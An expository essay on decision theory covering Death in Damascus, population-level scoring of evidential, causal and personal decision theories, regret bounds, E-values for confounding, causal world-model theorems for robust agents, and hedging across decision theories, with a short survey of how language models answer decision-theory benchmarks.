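In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows CDT can ignore the probability that the box is full. In Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper also discussed in 1978, she needs a probability for where Death will be but can't settle on a stable one. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death will go to the city written in Death's appointment book, which is based on an excellent prediction of where the man will be.

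Suppose that the book is right 99% of the time, that the man values survival at $1,000,000, and that the journey costs him $1,000. Let q be his probability that Death will be in Aleppo. Under CDT, his options are worth:

- staying: q × $1,000,000
- fleeing: (1 − q) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

If he is sure that he will stay, q is 0.01. Staying is then worth $10,000 and fleeing $989,000, so he decides to flee. Once he expects to flee, q is 0.99, so fleeing is worth $9,000 and staying $990,000. He then decides to stay, and q falls to 0.01 again, so he always prefers the city he doesn't expect to be in.

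The man holds Death's location fixed while he compares the two cities, as CDT requires. But his estimate of that location depends on his forecast of his own choice, so it is out of date as soon as he changes his mind. An agent who follows EDT or FDT gives himself a 1% chance of survival in either city. Staying is worth $10,000 and fleeing $9,000, so he stays and isn't tempted to pay the fare, though he too will almost certainly die.

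| Theory | What the agent holds fixed when she imagines acting otherwise | The error that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | The evidence she already has. Anything her act is a sign of may change. | She leaves out evidence, such as an urge, that would explain a correlation, and gives up smoking for nothing. |
| CDT | Everything her act does not cause, including past predictions. | She relies on odds about a prediction that her own choice makes obsolete, and pays to flee to Aleppo. |
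| FDT | Everything that does not depend on the output of her decision procedure. | She takes a forecast from height and brain volume for a model of her reasoning, and leaves $1,000 behind for nothing. |

### Scoring a theory by imposing it on everyone

People who say that a theory gets one of these cases right rarely say what they are measuring. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, quotes Joyce's conviction that CDT is right about Newcomb's problem and an equally firm statement by Levinstein and Soares that EDT is right about both Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus. He complains that neither claim comes with a formal argument, and that decision theorists call an agent's probabilities subjective but use the same symbols for them as for the true probabilities.

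His remedy is a structural causal model of a whole population, in which each agent is one setting of the background factors. The model includes each agent's decision theory D and her own model M of the situation, which may differ from the true one. She applies the usual EDT or CDT formula but calculates expected values from M. The true model then determines the payoff from her choice.

Sjölander then imagines a policy-maker who could make everyone follow the same theory, perhaps through education. He scores a theory d by E(U(d)), the average utility if everyone followed it. In the town with the lesion, 20% would get cancer under either theory. Everyone would smoke under CDT, for an average of $801,000, and everyone would refrain under EDT, for an average of $800,000.

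The example also reveals a difficulty with EDT. People refrain because only 7.3% of non-smokers get cancer, but once they all refrain, the rate among non-smokers is 20%. Sjölander touches on this difficulty when he admits a "touch of circularity" in asking an agent to condition on an act she has not yet chosen. He answers that the agent's model exists before the act and causes it, and that the facts may match the model once everyone has acted. In the town, the facts don't match the model because the policy has changed who the non-smokers are.

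Sjölander then proposes a third rule, personal decision theory (PDT), under which an agent chooses the act that she expects to give her the most utility. EDT and CDT, as he defines them, use population averages instead. If smoking is better for 70% of people and worse for the other 30%, then 30% would choose badly if everyone followed CDT, because they would all smoke, but nobody would choose badly if everyone followed PDT and knew their own case. He adds that there is little point at this individual level in distinguishing causal from evidential utility, because the agent's utility from an act is the same whether she chooses it or something forces it on her. This agrees with the tickle defence, in which EDT and CDT recommend the same act once the agent knows enough about herself.

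He proves that CDT scores at least as well as any theory that gives everyone the same act, including EDT, and that PDT scores at least as well as any theory at all. He assumes that the agents' models are correct, at least in the parts their theory uses, and that a theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to. The result for PDT isn't surprising, since an agent with a correct model in this case knows exactly what would happen to her under every option.

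Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption, because the predictor may respond to the agent's theory as well as her act. She may study eye movements or neural activity, for example, which could vary with the theory. Let x be the small sum, z the large one, and Δ the increase in the chance that she forecasts two boxes if everyone follows CDT instead of EDT. Under CDT everyone takes both boxes and gains x, but the box is full less often, which costs zΔ on average. CDT therefore scores higher only if

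Δ < x/z.

With the usual sums of $1,000 and $1,000,000, x/z is 0.001, so EDT scores higher if the policy-maker's choice of theory changes more than one prediction in a thousand. If the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever theory the policy-maker imposes, Δ is 0.98, and CDT averages $11,000 while EDT averages $990,000. If the predictor instead uses only facts that the change of theory doesn't alter, such as age, sex and education, Δ is 0 and CDT scores $1,000 higher.

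We can't infer Δ from the predictor's record. Suppose the predictor looks only at education and is right 99% of the time because philosophers learn CDT and nearly everyone else takes one box. If the policy-maker converted the philosophers to EDT, the predictor would still forecast two boxes for them. An EDT agent takes one box if the probability of a two-box forecast is more than 0.001 higher for two-boxers than for one-boxers. But whether EDT scores higher depends on whether Δ, the change in forecasts from imposing a different theory, exceeds 0.001. The distinction between observing and intervening therefore applies to choosing a theory as well as choosing an act.

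Sometimes the best policy is to randomise. If a small probability of taking both boxes barely raises the chance that the predictor forecasts two boxes, people can take both occasionally at almost no cost. For example, if that chance is the square of the probability of taking both, the best policy is to take both one time in 2,000, which earns an average of 25 cents more than always taking one.

Sjölander's score is precise, but a two-boxer can object that it evaluates the choice of a theory rather than the choice of boxes. The policy-maker chooses a theory before the predictor makes a forecast, so she is in the same position as the agent who can sign a contract. A causal decision theorist could vote to teach everyone EDT and still maintain that a person facing the boxes should take both. Sjölander says that the right measure depends on one's perspective and doesn't expect everyone to accept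 his. His agents also decide only once, which leaves out agents that learn through repeated trials against a predictor.

The assumption of correct models is a greater limitation for counterfactual resiliency. Sjölander acknowledges that without further assumptions nobody can tell which theory will score best, because agents' models may be wrong to different degrees. Suppose that in the town example the story about the lesion is false, and smoking itself raises the risk of cancer from 7.3% to 44.7%. The records of who smokes and who gets cancer are the same in both cases. CDT agents who believe in the lesion will all smoke and average about $554,000. EDT agents will look at the same records, refrain, and average about $927,000. EDT now wins by about $373,000, whereas CDT won by $1,000 when the story was true. Even a small doubt about the lesion might therefore be a reason not to smoke, depending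 on how large the doubt is.

### What language models do

A language model might know what each theory recommends without favouring any of them, so researchers need to test competence and preference separately. DTBench, a Redwood Research benchmark described by Epoch AI, does this with 407 questions that have correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that more capable models have attitudes more favourable to EDT. But Emery Cooper, who went through the attitude answers of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, points out that some of the questions also measure other things. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her agent will behave more as CDT recommends, and "no" counts as the CDT answer. On a question resembling the smoking lesion, the model chose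 the equivalent of not smoking, although FDT and EDT with the tickle defence both favour smoking. Kundu and colleagues tested behaviour directly by having nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and telling them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six moved steadily from always defecting to always cooperating as the score rose. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level and tended to reason that it had no control over the other player, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all at 100%. With only ten samples for each decision, small differences mean little. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also responded to similarity scores that were random noise, so a model can reason as EDT recommends about a connection that doesn't exist. An informal LessWrong post, *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, reports that the leading models take one box and smoke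 ("thirder" refers to a different puzzle), but its author calls it an exploration and not a rigorous test.

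## How large an error a choice can survive

With the town's figures, a doubt of about 0.3% about the lesion story is enough to make smoking a bad choice for someone who mostly believes it. This calculation relies on a general relation between the errors in an agent's estimates and the value she can lose by acting on them.

### The 2e bound

Suppose an agent estimates the value of each option and takes the one with the highest estimate. Write V(a) for the true value of option a and W(a) for her estimate of it, and suppose that no estimate is wrong by more than e. She takes a, but b is the best option. Since V(b) is at most W(b) + e, and V(a) is at least W(a) − e,

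V(b) − V(a) ≤ W(b) − W(a) + 2e ≤ 2e.

The last step holds because she would not have taken a if W(b) had been higher. The left-hand side is her regret, the value of the best available choice minus the value of the choice she made. It can't exceed 2e, however many options she has.

If W(a) is more than 2e above every other estimate, a really is the best option, because errors of size e can create a false lead of at most 2e. The commuter expects to take 29 minutes by bicycle and 40 by bus, so cycling is the right choice as long as each estimate is off by less than five and a half minutes, half the 11-minute gap. If she trusts the bus timetable, the cycling estimate alone can be off by up to 11 minutes. Cycling then stays ahead until the chance of a flood reaches three in four, when the expected cycling time is 25 + 20 × 0.75 = 40 minutes.

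No smaller bound would hold in general. Suppose she expects both trips to take 35 minutes and breaks the tie by cycling. If the ride takes 40 minutes and the bus would have taken 30, each estimate is off by 5 minutes and she loses 10, which is exactly 2e. A loss this large occurs only when the errors make the worse option look better than it is and the better option look worse than it is.

An error that adds the same amount to every option doesn't change which one is best. If she forgot to count the ten-minute walk from the office gate that ends both trips, her estimates should have been 39 and 50 minutes, but cycling is still 11 minutes faster. So when she applies the bound, e needs to cover only the part of each error that is left after subtracting what they all share.

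### Uncertainty inside and outside the average

Where an agent knows that she is uncertain, she can include the uncertainty in her estimates. Lewis's 1981 version of causal decision theory (CDT) does this with dependency hypotheses, the complete accounts of how outcomes depend on her acts. The value of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K & A),

where K ranges over the hypotheses, such as "dry" and "flooded", and P(K) is the agent's probability for each.

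In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow explains why Lewis's hypotheses specify the chance of each outcome rather than which outcome would happen. Suppose a bet costs $100 and pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both false. A rule that weights outcomes by the probability of such statements gives both outcomes zero weight, so it values the bet at $0 and implies that you may as well take it. Weighting the outcomes by their chances instead gives the bet a value of −$99.50.

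The commuter's average leaves out the closed bridge, which would make the ride take 75 minutes. Giving the closure a 1% probability would have raised her estimate only from 29 minutes to about 29.5, but it would have let her learn from later evidence. Suppose she then passes a lorry carrying road barriers, which is 50 times as likely if the bridge is closed as if it is open. Her probability for the closure rises from 1% to about 34%, her estimate for the ride rises to about 44 minutes, and she takes the bus. Updating on evidence multiplies the old probability, so if she had started at zero, it would have stayed at zero however many lorries she saw.

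Adding hypotheses helps, but an agent can't list them all. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) says that assuming the truth is on the list is often unrealistic, especially for agents in the physical world, which is far more complex than they are. One response it describes is to accept a regret bound with a linear term, whose size depends on the distance between the real environment and the nearest models the agent considers. Under such a bound, an agent that learns from experience may keep losing something in every round, and the loss is small only if one of its models is nearly right.

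### Thresholds in Newcomb's problem

Whether errors are shared or opposite explains much of how the theories behave in Newcomb's problem. If an agent who follows CDT is wrong by 50 percentage points about the probability that the opaque box is full, she misjudges the value of each option by $500,000. The 2e bound allows a loss of up to $1,000,000, but she loses nothing because the error is the same for both options and cancels.

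For an agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT), each percentage point of predictor accuracy adds $10,000 to the value of one-boxing and takes $10,000 from the value of two-boxing. At 99% accuracy, one-boxing is ahead by $979,000. The true accuracy could therefore be almost 49 points lower before her choice changed, which happens at 50.05%, the threshold that Neal's inequality gives.

A CDT agent would take both boxes however accurate the predictor was. Some philosophers think one-boxing is plainly rational if the predictor is certain to be right, since the choice is then between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides with Howard Sobel, who argued that even then someone who took one box would have done better by taking both.

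CDT's advice is much more fragile if the agent suspects that her choice affects the contents, perhaps through a trapdoor. Suppose she has credence c that the box will be full if she takes it alone and empty if she takes both. Otherwise she treats the contents as fixed, with probability p that the box is full. Lewis's formula gives:

- one box: c × $1,000,000 + (1 − c) × p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: c × $1,000 + (1 − c) × (p × $1,000,000 + $1,000)

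The terms containing p cancel, and one-boxing is ahead by c × $1,000,000 − $1,000. She should therefore take one box if c exceeds 0.001. At a credence of 1%, one-boxing is $9,000 better. If she also suspects the opposite trick, where the box is filled only for people who take both, c must exceed her credence in that trick by more than 0.001.

This threshold is low because the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one. If the transparent box held $500,000, she would need a credence above one half, and the EDT agent would need a predictor who is right more than 75% of the time.

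The same calculation applies to doubts about the lesion. Smoking is $1,000 better if the lesion story is true and about $373,000 worse if smoking itself causes the extra cancers, so a CDT agent should not smoke once her credence in the second possibility exceeds roughly 1,000/374,000, or 0.27%.

Calling a choice resilient makes little sense without naming the error it survives. Two-boxing on CDT's advice survives any mistake about the boxes' contents or the predictor's record, but it depends on near certainty that there is no trapdoor. One-boxing on EDT's advice is safe against the trapdoor and a large overestimate of the predictor's accuracy, but EDT can still go wrong when there is a hidden common cause, such as the lesion.

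### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

How much credence the lesion story deserves depends partly on whether a hidden common cause could produce records like the town's. Epidemiologists call such a cause an unmeasured confounder. They often have to consider one, because they can see who was exposed to something and who fell ill but can't always run an experiment. *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) introduced the E-value, which measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain an observed association.

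In VanderWeele's definition, the E-value is the minimum strength of association that a confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the observed association completely, given the factors that researchers have already measured. It uses risk ratios. In the town, 44.7% of smokers and 7.3% of non-smokers get cancer, so the risk ratio RR is about 6.15. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula for ratios above 1:

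E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For the town this is 6.15 + √(6.15 × 5.15), or about 11.8.

We can derive the formula by asking how large a ratio a lesion could produce if smoking were harmless. Suppose the lesion multiplies the risk of cancer by g and is h times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. The ratio is largest when every smoker has the lesion and one in h non-smokers does, and it then equals gh/(g + h − 1). If we set both g and h to E, and the ratio to RR, we get the formula above. A lesion that is weaker in one respect could still account for the town's records if it were strong enough in the other. For example, one that multiplied the risk by only 8 would have to be at least 23 times as common among smokers.

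The town's lesion is strong enough to explain away the association, since it multiplies the risk of cancer by 16 and is about 17.5 times as common among smokers, so it could produce a ratio of up to 8.6. The whole association does come from the lesion, even though an E-value of 11.8 would impress most readers of a medical journal. The E-value shows how strong a confounder must be to explain away an association, but someone who knows the subject still has to judge whether one that strong is likely.

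A choice may also be more fragile than the association behind it. Suppose a smoker would quit only if smoking at least tripled her risk. A confounder could then change her decision by reducing the ratio of 6.15 to below 3, without explaining it away entirely. Applying the formula to 6.15/3, or 2.05, gives about 3.5. If she is worried about a lesion of strength 5, she would be wrong to take reassurance from the E-value of 11.8, because such a lesion could bring the ratio below 3.

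The main criticism of E-values is that researchers misuse them. Blum and colleagues documented examples in a survey of papers that reported E-values. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept this, but say that nearly any quantitative tool can be misused and that the remedy is better guidelines. They also point out that of the 69 papers Blum and colleagues sampled from the same journals for comparison, 52 apparently did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all. That is a good reason to want some kind of sensitivity analysis, but a weaker defence of the E-value in particular, because an author who reports a large E-value without asking which confounders are plausible may leave readers more confident than if they had seen no number.

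### From good choices back to a good model

The 2e bound implies that small errors lead to small losses. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a result in the opposite direction, that an agent whose regret stays low under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

Suppose we know how long each of the commuter's trips takes in each condition, and we want to infer from her choices what chance she gives the canal path of flooding. We tell her that somebody will flood the path with probability q and otherwise leave it alone, and we raise q until she switches to the bus. She switches when the overall chance of a flood reaches 0.75. If her own estimate is f, this happens when q + (1 − q) × f = 0.75. She switches at q = 0.6875, so f must be 0.2.

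If she is willing to lose up to a minute, she might switch when the overall chance of a flood is anywhere between 0.7 and 0.8. Our estimate of f could then be anything from 0 to a third. Richens and Everitt use many such mixtures of interventions to find the causal links among the variables as well as their probabilities. An informal account on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition that to control an outcome despite disturbances, an agent must know what affects it, what affects those causes, and so on.

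Their theorem says that if the agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything upstream of the utility. A local intervention changes one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for example by fixing its value or shifting it by a constant. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ. The model is exact when δ is zero, but it may miss weak causal links otherwise. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an agent with a slightly wrong causal model can find choices whose regret is proportional to the model's error, as in the 2e bound. For example, an error of 0.1 in the chance of a flood changes the commuter's estimate for the ride by two minutes, and she can lose at most two minutes as a result.

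The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine its utility. A doctor's diagnosis meets this condition, but her treatment does not.
- The best choice depends on how the environment behaves. If one option were always best, choosing it would reveal nothing.
- Regret stays low for interventions on every environment variable, including ones the agent can't observe. The proof lets the agent know which change has occurred.
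- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions, such as one where a variable changes only the spread of the outcomes and never their average.

The third assumption is the most demanding. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment, and who must assess their risks without experimenting. To do this well for any treatment, the doctor would need to know how diseases and symptoms affect one another. Few real agents can adapt to such a wide range of changes, and Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes would reveal less complete models. Their conclusion that robust agents need causal models is therefore much better supported than any claim that a successful agent already has one.

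In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Bellot, Richens and Everitt construct two causal models that fit the same observed behaviour of an agent but lead to opposite decisions when somebody intervenes on one variable. An observer who has only seen the agent succeed in familiar conditions can't tell which decision the agent will make after the intervention.

Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot moving tools around a factory. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replaced changes to the environment with a variety of goals. They consider agents that can observe everything relevant and pursue goals with up to n steps, succeeding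 at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If an action leads to some next state with probability P, an observer can recover P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with a probability of one half, the estimate implied by an agent's choices is off by at most 0.1 if the agent does as well as possible on goals of up to 51 steps. If the agent succeeds only half as often, the limit is about 0.14. For a probability of 1%, the limit for the better agent is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that an excellent agent treats a rare event, such as a closed bridge, as impossible. Richens and colleagues also prove that choices aimed only at the next state give no useful information about the probabilities, even if every choice is optimal.

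In 2026 researchers turned to agents that are good on average or only at some things. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires low regret only on average over a set of test goals, and allows agents that randomise or see only part of their environment. His argument starts from a choice between two bets, where

regret = (chance of taking the worse bet) × (difference in success rates) / (better success rate).

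An agent that takes the worse of two bets 30% of the time loses 10% of the achievable successes if the bets succeed 60% and 40% of the time, but only about 1% if they succeed 51% and 49% of the time. Low regret therefore shows that an agent can tell clearly different prospects apart, but is only weak evidence that it can distinguish close ones. Because general agents are better at some tasks than others, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) gives a separate guarantee for each transition in the environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) examines what an agent must retain in memory from its history.

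None of these results shows that a good decision-maker can tell what would have happened under a different choice. Nayebi proves that even knowing exactly how likely each outcome is under each action doesn't settle this in general. Suppose two drugs each cure half of all patients. The same patients might recover on either drug, or each drug might cure exactly the patients the other doesn't. The cure rates are the same either way, so a doctor doesn't need to know which is true to choose between the drugs. But a patient who recovered on one drug would also have recovered on the other only in the first case.

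## Deciding while unsure which decision theory is right

An agent facing Newcomb's problem may know exactly how the predictor works and still be unsure whether to follow evidential decision theory (EDT) or causal decision theory (CDT). Philosophers call this decision-theoretic uncertainty. It differs from the uncertainty of the doctor choosing between two drugs, who is unsure about the world. Decision-theoretic uncertainty is hard to avoid, since people who know all the arguments still disagree about which theory is right.

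### Weighing the theories

Schmidtz and Wright's *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) recounts that Nozick returned to Newcomb's problem in 1974 and again in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). By 1993 he had noticed that people's answers change with the sums in the boxes. He proposed giving each theory a weight, multiplying the value it assigns to an act by that weight, adding the results, and choosing the act with the highest total. *Evolution in Action*, Reason's review of the book, presents this as a response to our not being fully confident in either theory. Nozick goes further in a passage quoted in MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), where he writes that the weights measure the "legitimate force" of two principles that are both partly right.

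The philosopher William MacAskill kept the sum but made the weights credences, first in that thesis and then in MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*. He argues that this explains where the weights come from, which Nozick's account does not. It also means that a good new argument for CDT should change them. For an act A, the total is

P(EDT) × (value of A under EDT) + P(CDT) × (value of A under CDT).

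In Newcomb's problem with a 99% predictor, EDT favours one box by $979,000 and CDT favours both by $1,000. If c is the agent's credence in EDT and the rest goes to CDT, one-boxing wins when

c × $979,000 > (1 − c) × $1,000,

which means when c is above about 0.1%. Someone who is 99% sure of CDT should therefore take one box. More generally, if the transparent box holds T, the opaque box may hold M and the predictor is right with probability R, the threshold is T / ((2R − 1) × M). It rises quickly as the prize shrinks:

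| Possible prize in the opaque box | EDT's lead for one box | Credence in EDT needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $979,000 | 0.1% |
| $100,000 | $97,000 | 1% |
| $10,000 | $8,800 | 10% |
| $2,000 | $960 | 51% |

With 5% credence in EDT, she takes one box in the first two rows and both boxes in the last two. Dividing both sums by a thousand changes nothing, because only their ratio matters. The table assumes that each dollar is worth the same to her. MacAskill would be roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 1% chance of $1,000,000, which puts his threshold at about 1%.

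### Do people already hedge?

MacAskill supports the method with two cases in which the predictor is always right and the opaque box is empty unless the predictor foresaw that the agent would take it alone. In the first, the transparent box holds a stick of gum, and the opaque box, if filled, holds the means to save a million lives. In the second, the transparent box holds the means to save a million lives, and the opaque box, if filled, holds the same plus a stick of gum. In both cases, EDT recommends taking only the opaque box and CDT recommends taking both. MacAskill thinks taking both is clearly wrong in the first case, where only gum is at stake according to CDT, and taking one is clearly wrong in the second, where only gum is at stake according to EDT.

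If an agent faces both cases at once and hedges, she takes one box in the first and two in the second. Both theories reject that combination, but every other combination risks a million lives for some gum.

MacAskill explains two well-known intuitions in the same way. Most people agree with CDT that the smoker in the lesion problem should smoke, but they agree with EDT that Paul shouldn't press the button in Andy Egan's Psychopath Button. Pressing it would kill all psychopaths. Paul would like a world without them and is almost certain he isn't one, but he believes only a psychopath would press the button, and he very much wants to live. CDT recommends pressing it because doing so wouldn't make him a psychopath. MacAskill estimates that the stakes are about ten times as high for EDT as for CDT in the lesion problem, and more than 99 times as high in Psychopath Button. Someone with 5% credence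 in EDT would therefore smoke but not press the button.

The explanation depends on these ratios, which come from MacAskill's guesses about what risks the two characters would accept. In the town described earlier, EDT's lead is about 373 times CDT's, so the same person would give up smoking. But Yudkowsky and Soares think smoking is the right choice with the same payoffs.

*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake for EDT than for CDT. This is some evidence that people respond to stakes, but they might do this because they don't quite believe the story and suspect that their choice affects the contents. MacAskill replies that his intuitions stay the same if ten thousand lives replace the gum. His reply doesn't rule this explanation out, because in the first case a suspicion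 of just over 1% would still be enough to justify one-boxing under CDT.

If people do hedge between decision theories, their willingness to take one box is weak evidence for EDT. MacAskill, once a committed one-boxer, felt almost no inclination to take only the opaque box when it might hold $20 and the transparent box held $10. He felt inclined to only when the opaque box might hold about twenty times as much as the transparent one. With a perfect predictor, that ratio corresponds to a credence in EDT of about 5%.

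### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill and colleagues use hedging to argue that altruists should usually act as EDT recommends, even if they think CDT is much more likely to be right. In their main example, one box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. A second box holds ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor predicted that the agent would take only that box, and none otherwise. Under EDT, taking only the second box saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8 lives. Under CDT, taking both is better by one life.

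With these stakes, an agent with 1% credence in EDT should take both boxes, because 0.01 × 8.8 is much less than 0.99 × 1. The advantage EDT assigns to taking one box would have to be more than 11.25 times as large to change her choice.

Suppose that other people, perhaps far in the future or on distant planets, reason much as she does and face similar boxes. She can't affect what they do, so CDT's lead is still one life. But her taking one box is evidence that they will too, and as an altruist she cares about their patients as much as her own, so EDT's lead grows with the number of such people. If their choices always matched hers, eleven of them would be enough to favor taking one box. If her taking one box made each of them only one percentage point more likely to do the same, it would take about 1,025. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁶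 people could live on Earth in the future, and they consider their own numbers conservative.

Few of those people will ever face Newcomb's problem, but the argument is meant to cover any choice on which EDT and CDT disagree. It also works for an agent who divides her credence between CDT and functional decision theory (FDT), since FDT can also take correlated choices into account. The claim that her choice is evidence about strangers at all is more doubtful. A supporter of the tickle defence could say that she already knows how people like her tend to reason, so her actual choice may tell her almost nothing more.

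The wager also fails if she cares only about her own patients, or if the other agents' choices work against hers. MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which one box holds $10,000 for charity and the other holds either $20,000 or nothing. Her evil twin faces the same choice with half the money and always chooses as she does, but his donations cancel hers dollar for dollar. CDT still favours two boxes by $10,000, while EDT now favours one box by $4,800 instead of $9,600. She should then take both boxes unless her credence in EDT is above about 68%, so she may have to act on CDT even if she thinks EDT is more likely to be right.

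Other agents might also tend to do the opposite of what she does. If there were exactly as many of these agents as agents who choose as she does, EDT would be indifferent and CDT would determine her choice. If there were more of them, EDT too would recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill and colleagues think an exact balance would be a striking coincidence, and that she should expect more people to resemble her than to do the opposite, unless she has a reason to think she is unusual.

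An infinite universe causes a different problem. With infinitely many copies of her, infinitely many patients survive whether the copies all take one box or all take two, so adding up lives no longer favours either. MacAskill and colleagues use a rule from Frank Arntzenius, which compares the expected value of two acts within larger and larger regions centred on the agent. One act is better if its expected value is higher in every region beyond a certain size. Under this rule the wager succeeds for any credence in EDT above zero. But moving the same people, with the same lives, to different places can change the result the rule gives. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that views which avoid leaving many infinite worlds incomparable will probably support the wager.

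### Whether the values share a scale

Adding values from two theories makes sense only if the values are in the same units. This is a serious obstacle for people unsure about morality. Someone deciding whether to kill one person to save five may be torn between a theory that counts lives and one that forbids killing, and neither specifies how many lives a forbidden killing is worth.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that the agent, not the decision theory, assigns values to outcomes, and that a life saved is worth the same to her whichever theory is right. EDT and CDT differ only in which probabilities they multiply those values by.

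This seems right, but a critic could complain that it lets EDT win too easily. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, would similarly outweigh average utilitarianism in a large population if we assumed that the two had equal stakes in a world of one person. MacAskill and colleagues answer that CDT can have more at stake on their scale, as in the evil twin case. But they think such cases are rare, so an altruist who uses their scale will nearly always act on EDT. She could prevent this by scaling down EDT's values as the number of correlated agents grew, but then a patient's life would count for less under EDT merely because other patients' lives were at stake.

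### When a small credence decides everything

The larger the stakes, the less credence a theory needs to determine the choice. The post *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives the wrong answer* proposes preventing this by giving EDT no credence if it fails a fair problem. It relies on XOR Blackmail. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends it only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay.

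Once she has the letter, paying would prove that she has no termites, so EDT favours paying by $999,000. Paying can't remove termites, so CDT favours refusing by $1,000. FDT also recommends refusing. A hedger who divides her credence between EDT and CDT pays if her credence in EDT is above 0.1%, which is almost exactly the threshold in Newcomb's problem. So anyone who takes one box because of a 1% credence in EDT should also pay the blackmailer.

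MacAskill accepts that hedging between decision theories can carry over a theory's faults. He regards this as the misfortune of an agent who believes a bad theory, and calls cases where a small credence is enough to cause it fringe. It is hard to treat those cases as fringe here, because the wager depends on small credences.

Giving EDT zero credence would solve the problem, but no later evidence could then raise that credence. A low credence may be enough when the stakes are limited. One commenter on the post, who gives EDT 0.01% credence, calculates that this adds only $100 to the expected value of one-boxing, less than the extra $1,000 from taking both boxes. But for an altruist, any fixed nonzero credence in EDT, however small, could still determine the choice if enough other agents' decisions were correlated with theirs.

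### Why hedge at all?

MacAskill and colleagues test the view that an agent should simply follow the correct decision theory, whether or not she knows which it is. They imagine a book from the year 10,000 that proves which theory is correct. It costs $5, and the agent facing the boxes of medicine will forget it after choosing. EDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both, so neither gives her a reason to buy the book. But refusing to pay $5 with lives at stake seems reckless. Suppose she gives each theory a credence of one half. Without the book, she would take one box. If the book proved CDT correct, she would take both and, according to CDT, save one more life. She gives this a probability of one half, so the book is worth half a life to her.

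MacAskill and colleagues also describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty. CDT then ranks both choices equally, while EDT strongly favours taking only the opaque box, so even someone 90% sure of CDT has nothing to lose by doing that. They recognise that this argument and the one about the book show only that her uncertainty should matter somehow. An agent could handle the empty-box case by using EDT only to break ties, which is much weaker than hedging.

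An agent might also doubt the rule she uses to hedge. If she needs a second rule to handle that doubt, she may need a third to handle doubt about the second, and so on. Sometimes this regress is harmless. Suppose she gives equal credence to two rules, one that values an act at the average of the candidate figures and one that values it halfway between the average and the lowest. If the act is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, the rules give 0.5 and 0.25. Applying both rules to those results gives 0.375 and 0.3125, and with further rounds both figures converge to one third. But if one of the rules values the act at the lowest figure, its result stays at 0 in every round, and the other results converge to 0 too, even if she gives that rule very little credence.

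MacAskill constructs an agent who is unsure how much risk to accept and whose best option alternates between two acts from one level of the regress to the next. He concludes that there may be no most rational choice for her. He replies to the regress in general that CDT and EDT are no less arbitrary if they allow for uncertainty about the world but not about themselves, and that at some level the rules an agent takes seriously will usually agree. The second point is more useful, because an agent can stop once every rule she considers gives the same advice. MacAskill and colleagues are more cautious, calling the regress a major challenge and assuming it has a solution, so the wager's conclusion applies only if hedging is rational.

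The main alternative to hedging is to follow the most credible theory. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) defends this approach to moral uncertainty because it gives consistent choices over time and doesn't require comparing values across theories. The second advantage matters less here, since decision theories can plausibly share a scale. Following one theory protects a person who favours CDT from the blackmailer. But suppose she gives CDT 40%, EDT 30% and FDT 30%. She would take both of Newcomb's boxes even though she thinks there is a 60% chance that a theory recommending one box is right, and no increase in the prize would change her mind. Following the most credible theory is also a rule for acting under uncertainty, so it needs justification as much as hedging does.

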